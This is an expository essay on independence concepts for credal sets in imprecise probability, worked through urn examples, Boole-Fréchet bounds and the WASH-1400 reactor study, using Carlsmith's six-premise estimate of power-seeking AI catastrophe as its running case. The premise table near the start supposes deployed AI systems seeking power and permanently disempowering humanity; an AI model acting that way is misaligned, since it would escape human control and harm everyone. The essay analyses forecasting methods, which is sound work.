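# Independence concepts for credal sets in chained risk estimates

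## Chained risk estimates and sets of probabilities

A chained risk estimate breaks a catastrophe into steps that must all occur and multiplies their probabilities. This requires a single number for each step, but people who make such estimates are usually unsure of their numbers, and a range, say 30 to 70 percent, is often a more honest statement of what they think. Ranges are harder to combine because "the steps are independent" can then mean several things, whereas it has essentially one meaning when every step has a single probability. The range for the catastrophe depends on which meaning applies. Imprecise probability, the branch of probability theory that studies these meanings, describes a person's uncertainty with a set of probability distributions (a credal set) instead of a single distribution.

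### A chain of six steps

Carlsmith (2021) made a well-known chained estimate of the probability that, by 2070, artificial intelligence (AI) systems seek power in unintended ways and so cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures within humanity's reach. The argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* has six premises, and the probability of each is conditional on all the earlier ones.

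| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would bring them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
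| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars or more | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5 percent. He treated it as a lower bound because such a catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises were false, and he would have added a percentage point or two for those cases. These figures reflect his view in April 2021. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

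Carlsmith also tested how much the product changes with the premises' probabilities. Low settings gave about 1 percent, and high settings gave about 40 percent. Moderate disagreements about each premise can produce a spread this wide, since six equal probabilities of 46 percent multiply to about 1 percent, and six of 86 percent multiply to about 40 percent. Carlsmith then drew the probabilities at random from distributions, which narrowed the spread, but he noted in a footnote that this sampling misses certain correlations.

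Suppose a program draws each of the six probabilities independently. All six land in the top quarter of their distributions about once in 4,096 runs, so products near the high end almost never appear. If the same facts would raise the probabilities of several premises together, high values will coincide far more often, and the narrow spread comes partly from the sampling method.

### Conditional and unconditional steps

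The multiplication in the table does not assume independence at all. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has occurred. The rule extends to six steps in the obvious way. Dependence between the steps is already inside the conditional probabilities. Carlsmith's comment on premise 4 shows this at work: he thought that taking premises 2 and 3 as true raises the probability of serious power-seeking a lot, and the 65 percent includes the increase.

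Treating the conditional probabilities as unconditional leads to errors. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the six premises as unconditional claims and notes this in a footnote. This does no harm there, because Thorstad disputes the reasoning behind two of the premises and multiplies nothing. But removing the conditions changes the probabilities. Premise 5 has a probability of 40 percent given the first four premises, whereas its unconditional probability is about 5 percent, plus whatever comes from routes that bypass an earlier premise. Multiplying six unconditional probabilities would count the doubt about the early steps repeatedly. If no step could happen without the ones before it, the unconditional probabilities would be the figures in the table's last column, and their product would be about 0.003 percent instead of the correct 5 percent.

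A milder case appears in Carlsmith's appendix, where he compresses the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent and again gets about 5 percent. The 35 percent is for the premise about the difficulty of alignment (building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways). He gave this premise 40 percent in the long version, which assumed strong incentives. The short version does not assume them, and without them fewer unsafe systems would look attractive to deploy. If strong incentives have a probability of 80 percent, the two figures imply a probability of about 15 percent for the alignment premise without them, because 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35.

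The same distinction applies to ranges. A *conditional step interval* is the range for a step's probability given that all earlier steps have occurred. An *unconditional step interval* is the range with nothing assumed about the other steps. Carlsmith's low and high settings are meant to be conditional, but he lists as a possible bias of the method that people may not fully update on the earlier premises when they assign a probability to a later one.

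### Two urns and their credal sets

Two urns are a convenient model of a two-step chain. The example comes from *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities* (Couso, Moral and Walley, 1999), which uses it to compare notions of independence. Each urn holds ten balls, each red or white.

- Urn 1 has 5 red balls, 2 white balls and 3 of unknown colour.
- Urn 2 has 3 red balls, 3 white balls and 4 of unknown colour.

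Somebody draws one ball at random from each urn. A red ball stands for a step that occurs, so two red balls stand for the catastrophe. The probability of red in urn 1 is 0.5 if all the unknown balls are white and 0.8 if they are all red, so its range is [0.5, 0.8]. The same calculation gives [0.3, 0.7] for urn 2. These are unconditional step intervals, since neither assumes anything about the ball from the other urn. The setup so far doesn't specify how the two draws are related. One person might draw both balls without looking, or the second draw might depend on the first.

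The credal set for urn 1 contains every distribution over red and white that gives red a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. Either function determines the other, because the lower probability of an event equals 1 minus the upper probability of its opposite (Couso and Miranda, 2018, *Introduction to imprecise probabilities*). White from urn 1 thus has a lower probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.5.

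Urn 1 can contain only 5, 6, 7 or 8 red balls, but the interval also includes mixtures, or weighted averages, of the four corresponding distributions. A set that contains every mixture of its members is *convex*, and the *convex hull* of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. An *extreme point* is a member that is not a mixture of two other members. The credal set for urn 1 has two extreme points, 0.5 and 0.8, while 0.6 and 0.7 are mixtures of these. The lower and upper probabilities of any event always occur at extreme points, so a calculation need not search the whole set.

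Filling the gaps in a set of distributions with mixtures doesn't change any lower or upper probability, and for most purposes it is harmless. Couso and Miranda warn that it may not be when independence matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example. Suppose two events are independent under each of two distributions, one giving each event a probability of 1/3 and the other giving each 2/3. The probability that both events occur is then 1/9 under the first distribution and 4/9 under the second. An equal mixture of the two distributions gives each event a probability of 1/2, but gives the pair 5/18 rather than the 1/4 that independence requires, so the events are not independent under the mixture.

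A chain also needs a *joint credal set*, a credal set over all the steps together. For the urns, its members are distributions over the four outcomes red-red, red-white, white-red and white-white. Each member has a marginal distribution for each urn, which gives the probabilities for that urn's ball regardless of the other ball's color. The two ranges restrict these marginals, but many joint sets fit the same two ranges.

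Ranges can lose information even in a single draw. For example, an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing blue has a range of [0, 2/3], and so does the probability of drawing yellow. These ranges omit the fact that the two probabilities add up to 2/3 in every member of the credal set, so blue and yellow cannot both be very rare.

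### Two readings of a credal set

Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* describes two ways to interpret a set of distributions.

One reading is that a correct distribution exists but the person does not know which it is, and the set contains the candidates they have not ruled out. The urns fit this reading well, since urn 1 contains a definite number of red balls.

On the other reading, lower and upper probabilities describe which bets a person will accept. If a ticket pays $1 when the ball from urn 1 is red, a lower probability of 0.5 means that the person is willing to buy it at any price below 50 cents, and an upper probability of 0.8 means that they are willing to sell it at any price above 80 cents. They have made no commitment at prices in between. The credal set then contains exactly the distributions under which no acceptable bet loses money on average. Buying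 at 50 cents gains 50 cents on red and loses 50 cents on white, so it rules out every distribution that gives red a probability below 0.5. Selling at 80 cents rules out every distribution that gives red a probability above 0.8. This reading does not require a correct distribution to exist. As Couso and colleagues note, a set and its convex hull are generally indistinguishable under this reading, because both make the same bets acceptable.

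The philosopher Isaac Levi, who coined the term "credal set", thought that people too often confuse two states of mind that correspond roughly to these readings. His *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* distinguishes the imprecise measurement of a definite probability from a judgement that is itself indeterminate. Indeterminacy need not come from unclear thinking. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi holds that a person may see quite clearly that the evidence does not justify any particular number.

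The difference affects which choices count as reasonable. Many people offered bets on the 90 marbles prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and also prefer a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". Daniel Ellsberg made the example famous in 1961, though some later experiments suggest that the pattern is less common than its fame implies. No single distribution supports both preferences for someone who maximises expected value, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Katie Steele with the point that if the person merely had trouble finding out their own definite probabilities, some distribution in the set would have to justify both choices, and none does. A credal set can therefore make sense of the choices only if the beliefs really are indeterminate.

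A set of probabilities needs a decision rule to go with it. The maxmin rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value across the distributions in the set is highest. For bets that pay $1, this means choosing red (lowest expected value 1/3) over blue (0), and "not red" (2/3) over "not blue" (1/3).

Carlsmith's ranges are harder to classify than either urn. He reported that his central estimate varied between about 1 and 10 percent with his mood and with which considerations were salient, which sounds like a definite opinion that is difficult to measure. But no fact like the contents of an urn determines the probability that alignment turns out to be hard. The range from 1 to 40 percent could also be a reason not to settle on a number.

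### Independence for one distribution and for a set

With a single distribution there are two natural ways to say that the colours of the two balls are independent. One is that the joint probabilities factorise: the probability of any pair of colours is the product of the separate probabilities. The other is that learning the colour of one ball leaves the probabilities for the other ball unchanged. Probability theory calls either condition *stochastic independence*, and a line of algebra shows why it can use one name for both. By definition,

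P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If P(A and B) equals P(A) × P(B), then P(B given A), which is P(A and B) / P(A), reduces to P(B), so learning A doesn't change the probability of B. Conversely, if learning A doesn't change the probability of B, then P(A and B) equals P(A) × P(B). The relation is symmetric because the product is the same whichever event comes first.

The argument divides by P(A), so it fails when P(A) is zero. In that case the product condition holds because both sides are zero, while the probability of B given A could be anything. Couso and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that no outcome of either experiment has probability zero. The urns satisfy this assumption, since each contains at least two balls of each colour.

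For credal sets the two conditions are not equivalent, even when no probability is zero. "Learning changes nothing" now means that the *set* of distributions for the second ball is the same before and after a look at the first. The set can stay the same even if individual distributions in it change. Take a joint distribution under which the first ball is equally likely to be red or white, and the second ball is red with probability 0.7 after a red ball and 0.3 after a white one. This distribution does not factorise, because each ball is red with probability 0.5, but two red balls have probability 0.35 rather than 0.25. Still, both 0.7 and 0.3 lie inside the original range for urn 2. A joint credal set can therefore contain this distribution and many others like it, while the range for the probability that the second ball is red stays at [0.3, 0.7] whatever the colour of the first.

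Factorisation also becomes ambiguous, because it can be required of every distribution in the joint set, of the extreme points only, or merely of the lower and upper probabilities. Miranda observes that a convex set cannot meet the first requirement, for the reason shown by the mixture with 5/18. The third requires only that the lower probabilities multiply and that the upper ones do too, which constrains the ranges but restricts the distributions behind them much less. Irrelevance is no longer automatically symmetric either, since according to Miranda the first draw can be irrelevant to the second while the second is relevant to the first. Multiplying the ends of the two urns' ranges gives two red balls a probability between 0.15 and 0.56, and whether that interval is correct depends on what one knows about how the draws are related.

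## Unknown interaction between steps

Couso and colleagues use the term *unknown interaction* for the case where a person has a range for each step of a chain but no opinion about how the steps are related. The joint credal set then contains every joint distribution whose marginal for each step lies in that step's credal set. Destercke's *Independence concepts in evidence theory* describes the same set as the result of considering all possible dependency structures.

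For the two urns, Couso and colleagues describe a way of drawing that fits this model. Someone numbers the balls in each urn from 1 to 10, picks one number at random, and takes the ball with that number from each urn. Every ball has a one in ten chance of being drawn, so the ranges for red, [0.5, 0.8] and [0.3, 0.7], remain correct. But the pair of colours depends on how the balls were numbered, which is not specified. In betting terms, the person has set prices for tickets on a single urn but has made no direct judgement about tickets that depend on both.

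### Bounds for a conjunction

Suppose first that the probabilities of two events are exact, P(A) = a and P(B) = b. A and B cannot occur together more often than either occurs alone, so P(A and B) is at most the smaller of a and b. For the lower limit, the probability that at least one of the events occurs is a + b − P(A and B). This cannot exceed 1, so P(A and B) is at least a + b − 1. It also cannot be negative. Together,

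max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

The argument extends to n steps. The chain breaks if at least one step fails to occur, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the steps' separate probabilities of failing. The probability that all n steps occur is therefore at least the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1). Both limits rise or stay the same when any step's probability rises, so with ranges the lower limit uses the lower ends and the upper limit uses the upper ends. If step i has the range [lᵢ, uᵢ], then

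max(0, l₁ + … + lₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all steps) ≤ min(u₁, …, uₙ).

No tighter limits are possible without information about dependence, because both limits can be reached. This can be shown with a random point on a line of length 1, where each step occurs if the point falls in a stretch as long as that step's probability. If all the stretches start at the left end, they overlap in the shortest one, whose length is the upper limit. The lower limit is reached when the gaps, the parts of the line where a step does not occur, are laid end to end. The probability of the whole chain is then the length they leave uncovered, or zero if they cover the line.

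Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) give the history of these limits in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories. George Boole had the limits for a conjunction in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that they are the best possible. Theodore Hailperin reviewed in 1986 how to calculate with interval probabilities in risk assessments. The limits are usually named after Fréchet, or after both Boole and Fréchet.

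### The urns again

Under unknown interaction, the probability of drawing two red balls lies in [0, 0.7]. The lower bound is 0 because 0.5 + 0.3 − 1 is negative, and the upper bound is the smaller of 0.8 and 0.7. This interval is wider at both ends than the [0.15, 0.56] obtained by multiplying the ends of the ranges.

The numbered balls show how each bound can arise. If the red balls are numbered 1 to 5 in urn 1 and 6 to 8 in urn 2, no number produces two red balls. If they are numbered 1 to 8 in urn 1 and 1 to 7 in urn 2, seven of the ten numbers produce two red balls.

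The probability that both balls have the same colour is even less certain, and its range is [0, 1]. Couso and colleagues show this with two joint distributions:

| Red-red | Red-white | White-red | White-white | Same colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Under both distributions each ball is red with probability 0.5, which lies inside both ranges, so both belong to the joint set.

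Part of this width comes from the unknown balls and part from the unknown connection between the draws. An example by Couso and Miranda shows the effect of an unknown connection alone. A roulette wheel gives red with a probability of exactly 0.5 on each of two spins, but the second result may depend on the first in some unknown way. The probability of two reds is then anywhere between 0 and 0.5, whereas independent spins would give 0.25. Unknown interaction therefore doesn't generalize ordinary independence to ranges, because it doesn't reduce to it when the ranges shrink to single numbers.

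### Six steps

With more steps, the gap between the product and the limits grows. If each of six steps has an unconditional probability of 0.9, the product is 0.53, and the probability of the whole chain lies between 0.40 and 0.90. If each has a probability of 0.6, the product is 0.047 and the limits are 0 and 0.60.

A bet shows why the lower limit is 0.40 even with no assumption about dependence. The bet uses six tickets, one per step, each of which pays $1 if its step occurs. Someone who buys all six at 90 cents each spends $5.40. The tickets pay $6 if every step occurs and at most $5 otherwise. So the buyer is in effect willing to pay at least 40 cents for the extra dollar that comes with the catastrophe. The lower limit is above zero only when the steps' probabilities average more than 83 percent for six steps, or more than 90 percent for ten.

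Carlsmith's six percentages are conditional, but these formulas apply only to unconditional probabilities. Incorrectly entering the six percentages would give a range of 0 to 40 percent. If each premise requires the ones before it, the running products in Carlsmith's table are the unconditional probabilities, and they give a range of 0 to 5.1 percent. The correct figure is then the upper limit, because the steps are as dependent as they can be and the least probable one occurs exactly when the whole chain does.

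### Partial knowledge of the dependence

People usually know something about how the steps are related, and this can narrow the range. Suppose an analyst is sure that the steps are positively dependent, meaning that each step is at least as probable given the earlier ones as it is unconditionally. By the chain rule, the probability of the whole chain is then at least the product of the unconditional probabilities. The upper limit does not change, because complete overlap is a form of positive dependence. If the analyst is sure that the steps are negatively dependent, the product becomes the upper limit.

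| What the analyst knows | Two red balls | Six steps at 0.9 | Six steps at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about dependence | 0 to 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0 to 0.60 |
| Dependence is positive or absent | 0.15 to 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.90 | 0.047 to 0.60 |
| Dependence is negative or absent | 0 to 0.56 | 0.40 to 0.53 | 0 to 0.047 |

Ferson and colleagues give the formulas for two events and suggest where each kind of dependence might arise. Machine parts with the same manufacturer and repair history tend to fail together. In contrast, if one of two backup systems always responds first to a certain kind of alarm, it takes wear that would otherwise fall on the other.

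With more than two steps, checking each pair for negative dependence is not enough. For example, if we toss two fair coins, any two of the events "the first coin lands heads", "the second coin lands heads" and "the coins land differently" are independent. The product of the three probabilities is 1/8, but all three events can never occur together.

An analyst who can put a number on the dependence between two events needs no range at all. Ferson and colleagues use two events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, whose product is 0.064. If r is the correlation between them (scoring each event 1 when it occurs and 0 when it does not), then

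P(A and B) = ab + r √(a(1 − a) b(1 − b)).

A correlation of 0.2 gives a joint probability of 0.101. For these two events, the correlation r can only lie between −0.339 and 0.831. A value of −1, for example, would give a probability of −0.124. At the ends of this range the formula returns 0 and 0.22, which are the Boole-Fréchet limits again. The result also depends on how correlation is defined, since a value of 0.2 on another common scale gives about 0.07.

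### The Reactor Safety Study

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, made early and much criticised use of such limits in assessing accident risks at American nuclear power plants. Reactors have backup parts, so many accidents require several parts to fail together. The analysts had failure rates for single parts but little information about how the failures were related. They described their method in an appendix published in the same volume as *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

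They first used the upper limit to check whether dependence could matter. If each of two pumps fails to start 1 time in 1,000, both fail at most 1 time in 1,000, against 1 in a million if the failures are independent. When the system as a whole already had a failure probability of around 1 in 1,000, even complete dependence between the pumps could at most roughly double the total, so they did not need to analyze it further. For three or more parts, they lowered the limit using whatever independence they could defend, because all the parts cannot fail together more often than any two of them do. Likewise, if two of the six steps at 0.6 are independent of each other, the upper limit falls from 0.60 to 0.36.

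The screen has a condition that also applies to chained estimates. The figure for a single part must include failures from the shared cause, unless that cause adds very little to it. A pump's failure rate in normal service does not limit how often two pumps fail under the heat of an accident. Likewise, a step's range based on ordinary circumstances does not limit what happens when everything goes wrong at once.

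Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, describe WASH-1400 as taking the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the independent and fully dependent values. The appendix confirms this, but the analysts used this method only when the screen showed that dependence could matter and further study produced nothing better. They then treated the probability of joint failure as uncertain and gave it a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with its median at the geometric mean of the two limits. They adjusted the limits if they had reason to favour one part of the range. Their lower limit was normally the independent value rather than zero, so they assumed that any dependence was positive.

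Their worked case concerns two sets of amplifiers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being miscalibrated. The limits for the probability that both are miscalibrated are 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, and the geometric mean of these limits is about 1 in 32,000. This is the median of a lognormal distribution, whose mean is higher. If 90 percent of the distribution lies between the two limits, the mean is about 1 in 3,500, roughly nine times the median. The mean is the relevant figure for the overall probability that both sets are miscalibrated.

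The Commission later appointed a group to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". Their example is the failure of three neighbouring control rods, where a single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. The lower limit assumed independent failures, which gives 1 in a trillion, a figure the group thought absurdly low. The upper limit assumed less than full dependence, with all three rods failing on 1 percent of the occasions when one does, which gives 1 in a million. The geometric mean of the two limits is 1 in a billion. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times as high. The group saw no reason to prefer a log-normal distribution to one that leads to the ordinary average.

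Samanta and Mitra agreed, and added that the method underestimates joint failures more and more as the individual parts become more reliable. For two identical parts with failure probability p, the limits on the probability that both fail are p² and p, and their geometric mean is p × √p. Using this mean assumes that once one part has failed, the other fails with probability √p, which is 10 percent for parts that fail 1 time in 100, but only 1 percent for parts that fail 1 time in 10,000. There is no obvious reason why a careless technician would be less likely to repeat a mistake on better equipment. Samanta and Mitra accepted the limits and were confident that the true probability lies between them.

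The choice of midpoint would matter just as much in a chained estimate. For six positively dependent steps, each with a probability of 0.6, the geometric mean of the limits is 17 percent and the ordinary average is 32 percent, and the limits provide no basis for choosing between them.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Lewis and colleagues preferred bounds to a single number when data were scarce, but added that bounds are useful only if they are not too wide. The obvious complaint about unknown interaction is that its bounds are too wide. For example, it is not very informative to learn that a catastrophe has a probability between 0 and 60 percent.

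The usual defence of the wide range is that it reflects the lack of any judgement about how the steps are related. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the probability of the catastrophe is above 5 percent. Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps, each 0.6, gives 4.7 percent, so the precaution is not worth taking. Slight positive dependence between the steps would raise the probability above 5 percent and reverse the decision. A person who has no grounds for assuming independence has no grounds for the 4.7 percent either, and the wide range at least makes clear that the decision depends on how the steps are related.

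The range from 0 to 60 percent seems right for someone who has no view about how the steps are related. Most people who make chained estimates do have a view, as Carlsmith did when he thought that two of his premises made a third much more likely. For them the range overstates their ignorance, and they should include that view and recalculate.

Someone can use these bounds to show that a risk is small, but seldom to show that it is large. If any single step has an upper probability of 1 percent, the probability of the catastrophe is at most 1 percent, whatever the dependence between steps. The lower bound on that probability is zero unless every step is quite probable.

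The defence does not help with a stranger result. Before anyone draws a ball, the probability that the ball from urn 2 is red has the range [0.3, 0.7]. Once the colour of the ball from urn 1 is known, the range becomes [0, 1], whether that ball is red or white, because the joint set contains one distribution under which the colours always match and another under which they never do. Couso and colleagues call this an extreme example of *dilation*, in which new information makes a range wider. It conflicts with what most people mean by independence, which is that the first ball's colour should not change their opinion of the second.

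## Epistemic irrelevance and epistemic independence

An analyst who thinks that the first draw has no bearing on the second can impose this directly on the joint credal set. The first draw is *epistemically irrelevant* to the second when the set of distributions for the second ball stays the same whatever colour the first ball turns out to have. If K is the joint credal set and K₂ is the credal set for the second ball, the condition is

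{P(second ball | first ball is c) : P in K} = K₂, for c = red and for c = white.

As noted earlier, individual members of K may still make the second ball depend on the first.

Couso and colleagues also state the condition in terms of bets. If the first draw is irrelevant to the second, someone who would pay up to 30 cents for a $1 ticket on a red second ball would still pay up to 30 cents after seeing the first ball, whether it was red or white. The same goes for every other bet on the second ball alone.

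Peter Walley proposed epistemic irrelevance in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. Levi had defined a very similar concept, *confirmational irrelevance*, in 1980. Cozman notes in *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* that the two are identical for credal sets that are convex and include their boundary, and the urns' sets meet both conditions.

Levi and Walley both apply the condition even to outcomes that might have probability zero. Cozman shows the problem with applying it only to outcomes whose lower probability is above zero. A step with the range [0, 1] has no such outcome, because it might be certain to occur or certain not to, so the step would count as irrelevant to everything merely because nobody knows anything about it.

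### The irrelevant natural extension

Many joint sets satisfy the condition for given step ranges. The largest one adds nothing to the ranges except the judgement of irrelevance, and its name is the *irrelevant natural extension*. For the urns, each member comes from two choices:

1. Choose a probability of red for the first ball from [0.5, 0.8].
2. Choose a probability of red for the second ball from [0.3, 0.7], once for the case where the first ball is red and once for the case where it is white. The two values may differ.

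Couso and colleagues describe a three-urn procedure that fits this set exactly. Urn 1 is as before. Urns 2 and 3 both fit the earlier description of urn 2, but their unknown balls may differ. Somebody draws a ball from urn 1, then a second ball from urn 2 if the first was red or from urn 3 if it was white.

The joint set has eight extreme points, one for each combination of the highest and lowest values. In four of them urns 2 and 3 have the same proportion of red balls, and the joint distribution factorises. It does not factorise in the other four:

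| Red from urn 1 | Red from urn 2 | Red from urn 3 | Red-red | Red-white | White-red | White-white | Same colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the first ball is red with probability 0.80 and the second with probability 0.62. The product of these probabilities is 0.496, but the probability that both balls are red is 0.56.

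The probability that both balls have the same colour lies in [0.30, 0.70], compared with [0, 1] under unknown interaction. This range does not depend on the contents of urn 1, because the second ball matches the first with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 whether the first is red or white.

Bounds for more complicated bets are easiest to calculate backwards from the last step. Suppose a ticket pays $2 for two red balls, $1 for two white balls and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is at least 2 × 0.3, or 60 cents, after a red first ball and at least 1 × 0.3, or 30 cents, after a white one. Red is the better result, so the lowest expected value before the first draw uses the lowest probability of red, which gives 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45 cents. The same method gives an upper expected value of $1.26.

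De Bock (2017), in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, gives a general rule of this kind for many variables, which he calls the law of iterated lower expectation. The rule becomes more useful as the chain gets longer. With six steps, each with a range that stays the same whatever happened earlier, the joint set has 2⁶³ extreme points, or about 9 billion billion. Searching through all of them is infeasible, but working backward takes only 63 small calculations.

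### Irrelevance has a direction

In the three-urn example, the first ball is irrelevant to the second, but the second is relevant to the first. A red second ball multiplies the odds that the first was red by the ratio of the red proportions in urns 2 and 3, which can be anything from 3/7 to 7/3. Even odds can therefore fall to 3 to 7, a probability of 0.30, and odds of 4 to 1 can rise to 28 to 3, a probability of 0.90. A white second ball gives the same limits. This is another case of dilation, because the range for the first ball widens from [0.5, 0.8] to [0.30, 0.90] whichever colour the second ball is.

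The colour of the second ball is evidence about which urn it came from, and so about the colour of the first ball. But a red second ball favours urn 2 only if urn 2 has more red balls than urn 3, and nobody knows whether it does. Someone who sees the second ball therefore cannot tell which colour it makes more likely for the first.

For steps ordered in time, the natural judgement is usually about whether an earlier step affects the probability of a later one. Suppose step 1 is a storm that cuts the power to a hospital, and step 2 is the failure of the backup generator. An engineer might give the failure a probability between 1 and 5 percent, with or without a storm. The conditional step interval is then equal to the unconditional one. The chained estimate does not require a judgement about what a failed generator would indicate about the weather. An investigator who starts from the failed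 generator and asks whether there was a storm would need that judgement, and forward irrelevance does not provide it.

Forward irrelevance is stronger in one respect than a chained estimate needs. It requires the range for step 2 to be the same even when step 1 does *not* occur, a case the multiplication never uses. Many chains fail this requirement. In Carlsmith's argument, power-seeking by deployed AI systems cannot grow to the point of disempowering humanity if no deployed system seeks power. Premise 4 is therefore relevant to premise 5, whatever ranges the analyst chooses. The multiplication is still valid because it uses conditional probabilities.

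### Epistemic independence

Two steps are *epistemically independent* when each is epistemically irrelevant to the other. The largest joint set that satisfies this for given step ranges is the *independent natural extension*. For the two urns, it contains every joint distribution that meets two conditions:

- The second ball is red with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, whichever colour the first ball has.
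- The first ball is red with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, whichever colour the second ball has.

The second condition excludes the distribution (0.56, 0.24, 0.06, 0.14), under which the first ball has a probability of 0.90 of being red given that the second is red. The range for the probability that the balls have the same colour narrows slightly, from [0.30, 0.70] to [19/59, 40/59], or about [0.32, 0.68].

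The odd-looking fractions come from a short calculation. Divide the total probability into equal units, and suppose that red-red gets 28 of them.

1. After a red first ball, the second is red at most 70 percent of the time, so red-white needs at least 12 units.
2. When the second ball is red, the first is red at most 80 percent of the time, so white-red needs at least 7 units.
3. When the second ball is white, the first is red at least half the time, so white-white cannot have more units than red-white. With red-white at its minimum, white-white can have 12.

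This makes 59 units, of which 40 are for balls of the same colour. No other allocation gives a higher share, so the upper limit is 40/59. The range for urn 2 is symmetric around one half, so swapping red and white there gives the lower limit of 19/59.

The distribution (28/59, 12/59, 7/59, 12/59) is an extreme point of the joint set, and it does not factorise either. The first ball is red with probability 40/59 and the second with probability 35/59. The product is 0.40, but the probability that both are red is 0.47. So the draws need not be stochastically independent even when irrelevance holds in both directions. Requiring irrelevance in both directions instead of one does not change the range for the probability of two red balls, which remains [0.15, 0.56].

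For more than two steps, De Cooman, Miranda and Zaffalon distinguish two versions of mutual irrelevance in *Independent Natural Extension*. In the weaker version, learning the outcomes of any group of steps leaves the beliefs about any other single step unchanged, while in the stronger version it leaves the beliefs about any other group of steps unchanged. They prove that the largest joint set is the same for both, so an analyst who starts from step ranges and wants the least committal result need not choose between them.

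### Dependence within the bounds

Both concepts allow the physical chance of step 2 to depend on step 1. It can in the three-urn procedure, because the first ball determines which urn the second comes from. The hospital generator might fail 1 percent of the time in calm weather and 5 percent in storms, or the reverse. Either way, the engineer's range would be 1 to 5 percent for both kinds of weather.

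De Bock gives an example with two epistemically independent coins, each with a probability of heads between 1/4 and 3/4. The joint set contains a distribution under which two heads have probability 1/8, two tails 1/8, and each of the mixed results 3/8. Each coin then lands heads half the time, but the second lands heads with probability 1/4 if the first lands heads and 3/4 if the first lands tails, a correlation of −0.5.

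De Bock describes epistemic irrelevance as "almost" stochastic independence, and as more realistic than exact independence when people assume independence mainly to make the mathematics easier. How closely it approximates exact independence depends on the width of the probability ranges. If the range for step 2 is [0.49, 0.51], step 1 can change the chance of step 2 by at most two percentage points. If the range is [0.3, 0.7], step 1 can change it by up to 40 points. The joint set therefore allows more dependence when an analyst knows less about a single step.

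This is hard to justify if the credal set is a list of candidates for a correct distribution. Someone who draws from two urns without looking may not know what some of the balls are, but this ignorance is no reason to suspect a link between the draws. As *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) explains, one cannot in general interpret the joint set as a collection of candidate distributions under which the steps are independent, because its extreme points need not factorise.

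The concept is much easier to defend if the set instead describes which bets a person will accept. De Cooman and colleagues consider an expert who reports only that information about one variable would not affect her beliefs about another. She may have no opinion about correct probabilities, and may not think they exist. They argue that an analyst who adds stochastic independence to her report could reach stronger conclusions than she would accept.

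Most ranges in chained estimates of unprecedented events are probably more like this expert's report than a count of balls. But an analyst with good reason to think that two steps are causally unconnected knows more than epistemic independence expresses, and should use a stronger independence concept.

### Is the asymmetry a defect?

Epistemic irrelevance can hold in one direction only, whereas independence under precise probabilities is mutual, at least when no outcome has probability zero. De Bock defends this asymmetry, which may seem like a flaw, in three ways.

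He first denies that there is any general reason to expect symmetry, and quotes the statistician Philip Dawid, who asked why the irrelevance of Y to X should imply the irrelevance of X to Y. The example of the three urns supports him, because the second ball is evidence about the first, while the range for the second ball does not change.

De Bock also points out that, in practice, a one-way judgement means the analyst reuses the range already given for a step, whatever value the irrelevant variable takes. This procedure does not provide a range for the reverse direction.

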